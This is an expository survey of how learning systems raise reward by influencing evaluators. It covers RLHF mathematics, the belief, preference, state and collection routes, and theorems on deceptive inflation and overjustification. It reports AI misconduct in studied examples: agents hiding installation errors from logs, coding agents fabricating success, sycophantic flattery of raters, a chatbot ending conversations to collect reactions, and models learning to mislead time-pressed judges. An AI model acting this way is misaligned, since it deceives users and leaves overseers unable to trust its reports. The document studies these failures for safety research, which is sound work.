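# How learning systems gain reward by influencing their evaluators: four routes, what rewards them, and what prevents them

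## How reward passes through an evaluator, and the four routes

Many machine-learning systems learn from evaluations. An *evaluator*, which can be a paid rater, a user, a program or another model, judges what the system did. A training procedure turns the judgment into a number, the *reward*, and shifts the system's behaviour toward whatever earned more reward. The system being trained is the *learner*.

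A learner can raise its reward by doing better work or by influencing the evaluator. For example, a customer-service chatbot may solve a customer's problem, or it may only convince the customer that the problem is solved. If the customer gives both conversations the same rating, training rewards both equally. Parts of this problem are called reward tampering, reward hacking, wireheading and manipulation. Following one judgment as it becomes a number helps show where an evaluator's influence on the reward begins and ends.

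### From judgments to reward

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how evaluators would judge an answer. Finally, the language model, now the learner, produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the evaluators, and an optimization procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

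The judgments are usually pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another in a comparison. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. For each comparison in the data, training reduces −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), which includes no measure of the answers' actual quality. This loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the rater.

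Products in daily use provide simpler data, such as a thumbs-up or its equivalent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can leave on its chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million responses, raising the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a response would get one. They used that probability as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety.

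In the last step the learner does not simply chase the highest score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard objective: maximize

average reward-model score − β × KL(learner, reference model).

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution of the learner's answers has drifted from that of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the learner's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. It penalizes drift toward better answers as much as an equally large drift toward more flattering ones.

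Developers often train the learner against a *frozen reward model*, which they do not update with new judgments during the run. No evaluator is present, so the learner cannot change anyone's mind. But the reward model still reflects whatever influenced the evaluators' ratings. If the evaluators tended to believe false reports of success, the model will score such reports highly.

### The chain and its links

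Several things stand between what a learner does and the number that training records:

behaviour → outcome → belief → value → rating → recorded reward

The learner's behaviour leads to an outcome, such as a trip booked or not booked. The evaluator forms a belief about that outcome from what they can see, and values only what they believe happened, according to their preferences. They express that value as a rating while in a passing state, such as being cheerful, tired or distracted. Training records only the ratings that somebody collects, which cover some evaluators, moments and outputs but not others.

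On the *honest route* the learner improves the outcome, and the other links carry the improvement through to the reward. Each of the remaining routes changes a different link while the outcome stays as it was:

- The *belief route* changes what evaluators think happened or how good they think the result is. In one of the examples in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), the evaluator sees only a log file, and an agent that keeps its errors out of the log earns a better judgment than its work deserves.
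- The *preference route* changes what evaluators want, so that the same result pleases them more.
- The *state route* works through an evaluator's passing mood, fatigue or attention. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell that fits here: social media algorithms may influence users' emotional state to obtain more likes.
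- The *collection route* changes who gives feedback, when the request for it comes, or what is put before evaluators. Hiding part of one result from a rater belongs to the belief route; changing which results come up for rating at all belongs here.

### Five ways to reach 80%

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to book a trip, and it succeeds for 60 of them. Everyone rates it honestly, giving a thumbs-up if they got the trip they asked for and a thumbs-down if they didn't, so approval is 60%. After another round of training, approval is 80%. Any of the following could explain the increase.

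| What changed | Trips booked | Thumbs-up | Users who rated | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Honest: 20 more bookings succeed | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Belief: the assistant tells 20 failed customers that the booking worked | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Preference: it persuades 20 failed customers that they did not want the trip | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
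| State: it flatters 20 failed customers into a thumbs-up | 60 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Collection: 25 failed customers leave before rating | 60 | 60 | 75 | 80% |

A developer who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart. Counting the raters would expose the collection route in this example, because 25 people are missing. The belief, preference and state routes match the honest case on every figure except the number of trips actually booked, and a developer who could easily measure that would have little need for thumbs-up data. The assistant can also combine routes. If it loses 10 unhappy users and flatters 12 others, it gets 72 thumbs-up from 90 raters, again 80%.

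A reward model does not solve this problem. Its input is the whole conversation, so in principle it could score a true confirmation above a false one. But it learns only from the ratings, and here the customers rated the two alike.

The flattery in the table is a form of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can work through more than one route. A compliment that cheers up a disappointed customer uses the state route. Telling a novelist that a weak chapter is excellent may use the belief route, if the novelist comes away thinking the editing session went well.

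### A test for each boundary

We can find out which link has changed by restoring each link to what it would have been without the learner's influence and checking whether the rating stays the same.

The test for the belief route is whether the rating would change if the person learned the facts. The 20 deceived customers would withdraw their thumbs-up on finding no ticket, and approval would fall back to 60%. The customers whom the assistant talked out of their trips already know they have no ticket, so learning the facts would not change their ratings. The test for them is whether their ratings would change by their earlier standards, the ones behind the request they first typed. For the state route, the test is whether the rating would change if the person were rested, or if the effect of the compliment had worn off. For the collection route, it is whether the rating would change if a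 randomly chosen user replaced the person who rated. A random draw from the 75 who stayed gives 80% approval, while one from all 100 gives 60%. If the learner has influenced what evaluators compare rather than who they are, the same test applies to a randomly chosen comparison.

The customer's factual beliefs should be tested before their preferences. If the assistant falsely describes a beach as polluted, the customer may stop wanting to go. The rating then fails by the customer's earlier standards, which looks like the preference route. But if the customer wants the trip again on learning that the beach is clean, the cause was a false belief. The customer's preferences have changed only if they know the truth and still no longer care for beaches. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the line between a person's beliefs and preferences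 is hard to draw cleanly, and that an AI system may not represent any such line internally. Testing beliefs first settles many cases by convention, but it doesn't show that beliefs and preferences are separate in the mind.

All of these tests also assume that the evaluator had a settled rating for the learner to disturb, which is often not the case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on six decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording makes salient. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that on several political issues the same person's answers months apart were almost unrelated. Ghafouri and colleagues propose identifying genuine preferences by whether they stay consistent over time, across equivalent wordings,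 and across orders of presentation. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

So a rating that changes a week later is weak evidence of influence on its own, because it might have changed anyway. The boundary tests need a comparison group of people who rated similar outcomes without encountering the suspected behaviour. If their ratings change just as much when they rate again, the learner probably didn't cause the change. The 18.6% figure is also relevant to the collection route, since it shows how much a verdict can depend on whose ratings count, even when no learner is trying to affect the selection.

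### Two hard cases

A customer asks an assistant for a flight to a southern city in August. The assistant replies, truthfully, that afternoon temperatures there will pass 40 degrees and that most of the museums on the customer's list will be shut. The customer drops the plan and leaves a thumbs-up. The assistant was rated highly but failed by the standard of the original request, so the test for the preference route comes out positive. Few people would want to train this behaviour away, though. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, do not want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them fixed.

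One repair is to ask whether the customer who had not yet heard the advice would still have wanted the flight if they had known about the heat and the museums. If not, their deeper wish for a pleasant holiday never changed, and the advice served it. This kind of good advice counts as the honest route, and the outcome is properly described as saving the customer from a bad trip.

The repair fails when the person's deeper wish changes too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health earns more reward than encouraging good habits. In the end she eats badly and is truly satisfied. She may know all the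 facts and be well rested, and only her earlier self objects. The paper shows that the mathematics alone cannot always determine which Alice has authority. When the formal structure of an example stays fixed and the story around it changes, the same influence goes from objectionable to desirable. The preference test can show that a person's wants have changed, but not whether the change wronged them. One common proposal for judging that is to compare the change with the "natural shift" the person would have undergone without the system, which somebody has to estimate.

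The other hard case is a deployed chatbot. When Han and colleagues gave the Love reaction its heaviest weight, live users left 28% more hearts than they did for the baseline model, but the share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. It ended conversations that users had not finished, and in one it answered line after line of gibberish with farewells. This happened because people often leave a heart as a closing note, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

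The warm farewells could have earned reward in several ways. They may have briefly lifted the user's mood, which would be the state route, or brought forward the point in a conversation at which people tend to react, which would be the collection route. The reward model may also have scored the word highly because it had accompanied hearts in the past, in which case the learner exploited a prediction error without influencing anyone. The 28% gain does not show which explanation is right, because the chatbot's whole tone had also become more cheerful, and a version with a lighter weight gained 9.7% without the repetitive goodbyes. An experiment could separate the explanations by asking users for a reaction at a turn chosen at random in advance, and if farewells lost their advantage, timing was the cause.

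### How earlier classifications cut the matter

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) models a person who rewards a machine with a remote control, pressing thumbs-up for 1 and thumbs-down for 0. It distinguishes between influencing the person (with a drug that makes people approve of anything), what the person observes, and the reward signal (as when a robot bangs its reward button against a wall). In a real example of misleading observation, a simulated hand learned to hover where it looked to a human judge as if it were gripping an object. For systems that keep learning a reward function from people, the paper adds a fourth route, corrupting the feedback data. For example, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils might ask its supervisor a leading question to which "paper clips" is the likely answer.

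The 2019 paper, which replaced that report, reduces the scheme to two kinds of tampering. One is tampering with the reward function or the feedback that trains it, and the other is tampering with the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues exclude "gaming", in which a badly chosen reward function rewards the wrong behavior and the learner gains reward without interfering. With a human evaluator, the belief route corresponds roughly to tampering with information. The preference, state and collection routes fall under tampering with the function or its feedback, although they need different tests.

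Carroll and colleagues make even fewer distinctions. Their "cognitive state" covers anything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This broad definition is convenient for proving general results about rewards that change under influence, but it merges three of the four routes. Krueger and colleagues add a distinction that it omits, between changing a user's interests and changing which users remain.

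The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts reward hacking by what the learner exploits: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment of tools and tests. It classes sycophancy, like excessive length, as exploiting surface features, and manipulation of a judge as exploiting the evaluator. The scheme is useful for finding where a failure shows up in an AI system, but it is too coarse to identify what happened to a human evaluator, since flattering a rater and deceiving one can fall in the same class.

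### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A learner will not necessarily take a route that would increase its reward. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

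In the booking example, the assistant has an incentive to lose unhappy users if it can drive them away and its score is the share of ratings that are positive. If the score were the number of thumbs-up, it would have no such incentive, because there are 60 both before and after the unhappy users leave. Deceiving 20 customers raises both the share and the number. Small details of how developers compute a score can therefore create an incentive for one route without affecting another. Everitt and colleagues say that an event can be an instrumental goal only if the learner can cause it and it would in turn increase the learner's reward. A diagram of causes and effects can rule out such a goal if no path runs from the learner's actions through the event to the reward. If there is a path, the diagram shows only that the goal is possible.

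Whether training reveals an incentive depends on which consequences get credit. Suppose each reply earns credit only for the rating that directly follows it. If a curt reply on Monday drives an unhappy customer away by Friday, the reply gains nothing from that customer's absence, and the incentive stays hidden. Now suppose the developers also run several versions of the assistant, compare their approval at the end of each month, and copy the one with the highest approval. Monthly approval includes the effect of losing unhappy customers, so the selection can favour a version that drives them away, even though nobody has altered the rating form or the score.

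A learner may not pursue a revealed incentive. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on manipulation, list the usual reasons as limited data, insufficient training, low capacity, or getting stuck in a locally good strategy. Good behaviour in a test is therefore poor evidence that an incentive is absent or hidden, and a larger model or a longer run may behave differently. A learner can also mislead or irritate people without any incentive to do so, so removing an incentive does not rule out the behaviour. Hiding an incentive is more fragile than removing it because the extra reward is still available, and Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly innocuous change to the learning algorithm can let the learner obtain it.

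## Hiding a failed installation: raters who see only part of what happened

A learner can gain by the belief route only if evaluators miss or misread part of the outcome. In an early case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using a person's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The system kept requesting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed, but these did not help, because a grasp and a near miss looked the same from that camera angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

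Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues analyze such failures mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, the rater reads only a log file, which takes the place of the camera. An assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on a graphics card. The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard any error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

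### From a log to a reward

The computer passes through a sequence of states, s, such as "drivers installed, CUDA failed, finished". The *return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those states, which measures how good the whole sequence is by the rater's own standards. The rater sees only an observation, o = O(s), which here is the log. Different sequences can produce the same log.

So the rater has to guess. Let B(s | o) be the probability they assign to sequence s after reading log o. The theory lets B be any set of probabilities, whether or not they are reasonable. The value of a log to the rater is the expected return under this belief:

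V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

When the rater compares two logs, they prefer o to o′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with believed values in place of scores. Here β measures how reliably the rater picks the log they value more, and is unrelated to the drift penalty in the RLHF objective.

Standard RLHF has no term for B. It treats each choice as a comparison between what actually happened in the two cases. Suppose observations are *deterministic*, which means that a given sequence always produces the same log, and that the developers have unlimited comparisons. The reward model then recovers, up to an added constant,

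G_obs(s) = V(O(s)),

which is how good s looks to someone who reads its log. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The developers want the policy with the highest J(π), the average of G(s) when the learner follows π. Training instead favours the policy with the highest J_obs(π), the average of G_obs(s). Skipping the reward model does not help. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a method that trains the learner on the comparisons themselves.

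### Why hiding the error wins

In the example, installing the drivers earns a reward of 1 and a working CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA reduces the reward by 5, and hiding the failure reduces it by a further r, because the user would rather know. Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that a rater who sees a log with the drivers and no mention of CUDA thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried.

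A success is worth 11 with or without the trick, and the log records it either way. A failure in plain view is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values its log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. It therefore looks 2 points better than an open failure, although it is 1 point worse. Averaging over successes and failures gives the value of each policy:

| Policy | True value, J | Value to the rater, J_obs |
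|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install the drivers, try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The rater in this example suspects a hidden failure half the time, so they are not especially gullible. RLHF favors hiding whenever that suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% when r is 1. If users minded hidden failures more, so that r was 5, the threshold would fall to 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect this threshold. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater's choices, varying the penalty and the level of suspicion, the learner switched between hiding and normal logging exactly at the threshold.

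The result depends on the rater's beliefs staying fixed while the learner changes. If the rater knew the learner's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J. They would know that the assistant always hides its failures, so they would read a log with no mention of CUDA as a certain failure worth −5, and the value of hiding would drop from 4.5 to its true 3. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Real raters might still grow more suspicious with experience, but a frozen reward model would keep scoring logs by the beliefs the raters held when they gave their ratings.

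### Two errors and a theorem

For any sequence, the rater's mistake is either an overestimation error, E⁺, or an underestimation error, E⁻:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Averaging them over everything a policy does gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). The policy that hides errors makes the rater overestimate the result by 3 points in the half of cases where CUDA fails, so its Ē⁺ is 1.5. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy:

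- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The rater overestimates the results more, and the policy looks better.
- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The rater underestimates the results less, but the results are worse.

Neither definition requires the learner to intend anything. Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because giving people more accurate information is usually good. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work to an adviser. This would give the adviser a fuller picture of the work, but it would waste time, because the student could explain the work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next.

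A more suspicious rater can lead to overjustification in the CUDA example. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a value of 1, but the rater values the resulting log at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because that is the only way to show that it isn't hiding anything. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF fails to select the best policy at every level of suspicion. This is because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to the rater than stopping, since it leaves either the same log or a visible success.

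Theorem 4.5 generalizes the connection, assuming that observations are deterministic. If a policy π* maximizes J but not J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but not J, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof rests on one identity. For any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaging over a policy gives

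J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference J_obs − J increases. This can happen only if overestimation (Ē⁺) rises or underestimation (Ē⁻) falls. If Ē⁺ rises, the change is deceptive inflation, because J_obs also rises. If Ē⁻ falls, the change is overjustification, because J also falls. In the 50% example, going from normal logging to hidden errors raises the difference from 0 to 1.5, entirely through more overestimation. In the 10% example, going from stopping to an open attempt raises it from −5.4 to 0, entirely through less underestimation.

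The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be, or how often the best-looking policy and the best policy differ. Overestimation also doesn't prove that training went badly. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which RLHF selects the best action and the rater still overestimates it, and another in which RLHF selects a poor action that the rater underestimates. Their examples also include learners that conceal bad luck. When an episode begins in a bad state that the learner didn't cause, the learner can get more reward by choosing a worse path that hides the bad start.

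### Paying to make a good impression

In the paper's other main example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Here normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log. The assistant can add a `--verbose` flag to record success, but this produces a long log that the rater would prefer not to read.

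Reward is easiest to count from the point at which Python is installed. Getting NumPy to work adds 5, a failure subtracts 1, and so does the long log. If the installation succeeds half the time, a quiet attempt is worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, a verbose attempt is worth 1.5, and stopping is worth 0, so the quiet attempt is the best choice.

Now suppose that a rater who sees nothing about NumPy thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant installed it quietly, and so values the silent log at 0.5. Stopping then looks worth 0.5, and a quiet attempt looks worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. The verbose attempt looks worth its true value of 1.5, so RLHF selects it. The assistant gives up half a point of true value to show the rater that it did the work.

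A more trusting rater causes a different problem. If the rater assumes a 90% chance that a silent log came from a successful installation, the log looks worth 4.5, and the assistant can get that value by stopping after it installs Python. RLHF then selects a policy that never tries to install NumPy. This policy shows deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the rater no longer underestimates anything and the true value has fallen.

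With these numbers, the assistant stops if trust is above 30% and uses the verbose flag if it is below. It never chooses the quiet attempt, because stopping produces the same log as a successful quiet attempt without the risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues show that in some cases raters can't fix the problem by answering comparisons differently. In their example, the best action and an acceptable one look identical to the rater, but the best one occasionally leads to a bad state that looks different. If the shared observation scores higher than the bad state, the learner prefers the acceptable action, which produces that observation every time. If it scores lower, the learner chooses to go directly to the bad state. Either way it never settles on the best action, so the rater has to see more, or the learning algorithm has to use something besides the comparisons.

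### Modelling what the rater believes

Standard RLHF fails in these examples partly because it treats a judgment about a log as a judgment about what happened. Lang and colleagues study a repair that builds the rater's belief into the learning algorithm. If people approve of a silent log because they believe the assistant succeeded, the algorithm should credit their approval to success, not to what the assistant actually did.

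Suppose the developers know B exactly. From enough comparisons they can work out V(o) for every log, up to a constant. Each V(o) is a weighted average of unknown returns, and B supplies the weights, so the developers have a set of linear equations for the returns. There are often fewer logs than sequences, so the equations alone would leave many solutions. But each return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and sequences share states, so the return of one sequence restricts the returns of others.

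Theorem 5.2 describes what remains undetermined. A return function fits all of the rater's choices if and only if it equals the true return plus a constant plus an element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B, the kernel of B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the believed value of every log unchanged. Γ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every change that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between these two sets the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the feedback identifies the true return. Otherwise, several return functions fit even unlimited feedback equally well, and some may reward the wrong behaviour.

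The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only the silent log has two possible explanations, a quiet success or stopping after installing Python, and the return for stopping can be calculated from other logs. It equals the return for installing Python and then failing at NumPy, minus the return for failing at NumPy without Python, plus the return for doing nothing. A rater who gives a quiet success a 10% chance values the silent log 0.5 above stopping. Only that 10% chance can explain the difference, so a quiet success must be worth 5 more than stopping, which is correct.

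The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, a return of 11 for each fits the data as well as 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors suppressed. A learner trained on the values 1 and 21 would suppress errors, even though its developers had modelled the rater perfectly.

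Lang and colleagues tried the repair on four versions of the examples, again with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward for each state to the rater's choice probabilities on 28 pairs of sequences and computed the best policy for those rewards. In each setting, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With the rater's belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Normal logging |
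| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Normal logging | Stop after drivers | Stop after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% success, 90% trust | Stop after Python | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |
| NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust | Verbose attempt | Quiet attempt | Quiet attempt |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings. Modelling the raters' belief found it in three and failed in one CUDA setting because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA setting is ambiguous too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct answer there to luck, so only the two NumPy settings show the method working for the reason the theory gives. The conditions were also as favourable as possible, since the algorithm was given the exact belief that had generated the choices.

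Developers would at best know B approximately. Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But an error of three percentage points can be enough to undo the repair. In the NumPy example with 10% trust, suppose the developers estimate the trust at 13%. They would divide the same 0.5 by 0.13 and conclude that a quiet success is worth about 3.8 more than stopping. A verbose success is worth 4, so the learner would go back to verbose logging.

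### Beliefs about features

A realistic computer system has too many possible sequences of states to list a rater's probability for each one, and people do not think in such terms anyway. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features of an outcome that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea by representing a belief as a list of feature strengths. For example, a rater who overlooks a security flaw in a program believes that the strength of the feature "insecure" is zero, so developers cannot learn from the rater's approval how much they would mind a flaw. But if the same rater marks down simpler programs whose flaws they do notice, the learning algorithm can infer from those ratings how much security matters to them and apply that weight to the flaws they miss.

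This still requires knowing what the rater believes about each program. To relax that requirement, Lang and Forré say that one belief model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other allows. Developers could then use a broad model that covers the rater's true one, without knowing the true one exactly. If the broad model is free of ambiguity, the feedback still determines the right values. But a model that allows more combinations is more likely to leave several explanations for the same feedback.

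They propose to obtain such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, adapted so that it forms the beliefs a human evaluator would form. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that those representations already contain the features people care about in a usable form and that the adapted model makes the same mistakes as the person. If the model noticed the security flaw that the rater missed, it would treat the rater's approval as approval of an insecure program, and the repair would fail.

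### What the theory assumes about raters

Raters' beliefs may be hard to estimate. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Those beliefs concern the agent's abilities rather than what happened in a particular run, but the two are related, because someone who thinks an assistant is competent will be more likely to read a silent log as a success. If a few introductory remarks can shift such beliefs, developers would need to estimate B again whenever the instructions or the assistant's reputation changed, and perhaps separately for each rater.

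Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks, where the number of things a rater might believe has no obvious limit. They had a second model examine the full record of the learner's actions, and they penalized the learner when that record gave evidence of deception. Their experiments also show the incentive operating outside a toy example, since small language models trained only on task success came to rely on a forbidden source of answers that such an evaluation could not detect.

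The theory also assumes a stateless rater, who forms the same belief from the same log every time. But a rater at the end of a long shift may skim a log and assume the best. Their B then differs from their B that morning, so a learner could benefit from presenting its work late in the day. Lang and colleagues don't model this, but note that others have modelled raters whose choices depend on a hidden, emotion-like state.

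Another limit, noted in *RLHS* (2025), is that the model counts the user's welfare only until the interaction ends. The penalty r stands in for the harm of a hidden failure, but the theory leaves out later events, such as a program that needs CUDA failing to start the next day. This matters for repairs, because later consequences may reveal a failure that was hidden from the log.

Perhaps the most important simplification is that observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on what the learner does. The assistant can keep an error out of the log, but it cannot write "CUDA installed successfully" there. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their assets are growing. One could extend the model by counting each message as part of the state. Theorem 4.5 would then apply, but B would have to specify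 how much the rater trusts every sentence the learner might produce. This extension would be needed to model an assistant that lies about a booking or makes a misleading case for a wrong answer.

Current systems do make such statements. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found that in 26% of failed runs the agent fabricated success, claiming results or completion and supplying fake evidence. This does not show that training on partial observations caused the fabrication, since agents could have learned it in other ways. But a rater who saw only the final report of such a run would be less likely to notice the failure than the rater reading the CUDA log, who might at least have become suspicious about the missing line.

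## Persuading judges who are short of time: a 2024 experiment and its re-examination

The log in the CUDA example did not contain the hidden failure, so the rater could not have found it by reading more carefully. Other evaluators have all the evidence but not enough time to go through it.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, measured how much a time limit can matter. They hired people to write multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,000 words. When three people had read the whole passage, their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. Other people read the question first, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and 5 more to answer. On half of the questions, most of them answered incorrectly. That share is partly a result of the design, because the question writers earned a bonus for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right.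 A later experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), also found that participants with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material.

Evaluators who are short of time have to rely on signs of quality, such as a quotation or a confident explanation, and a learner can produce those signs without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches this behaviour when nobody intends it to. The behaviour belongs to the belief route, because the evaluators wanted correct answers and would have withdrawn their approval if they had known the answers were wrong.

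### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* measures whether an output is correct, and the *human reward* measures whether an evaluator with limited time thinks it is. The *training reward* is the automatic substitute for the human reward used to train the learner, usually a reward model. The learner can therefore learn to mislead evaluators only if this substitute has the same weaknesses as they do, such as susceptibility to rhetorical arguments.

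The first task used the QuALITY questions, cut down to two options each: the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The learner had to pick an option and argue for it. It started as Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, which the team had fine-tuned to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. They then trained it in two ways:

- The *task-specific* reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages. The verdicts came from an earlier study of AI debate, in which the judges had no time limit.
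- The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply.

The second task was programming. The APPS collection pairs each problem with an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. No large set of human verdicts existed for this task, but in a pilot study the team found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those verdicts.

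In the human study, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage beside it, though reading the passage at 250 words a minute would have taken about 15 minutes. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that each output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

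### More approval, little more correctness

Across the three settings, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
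| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This matters because if the model improved, its remaining mistakes would be on harder questions, where they might be harder to spot anyway.

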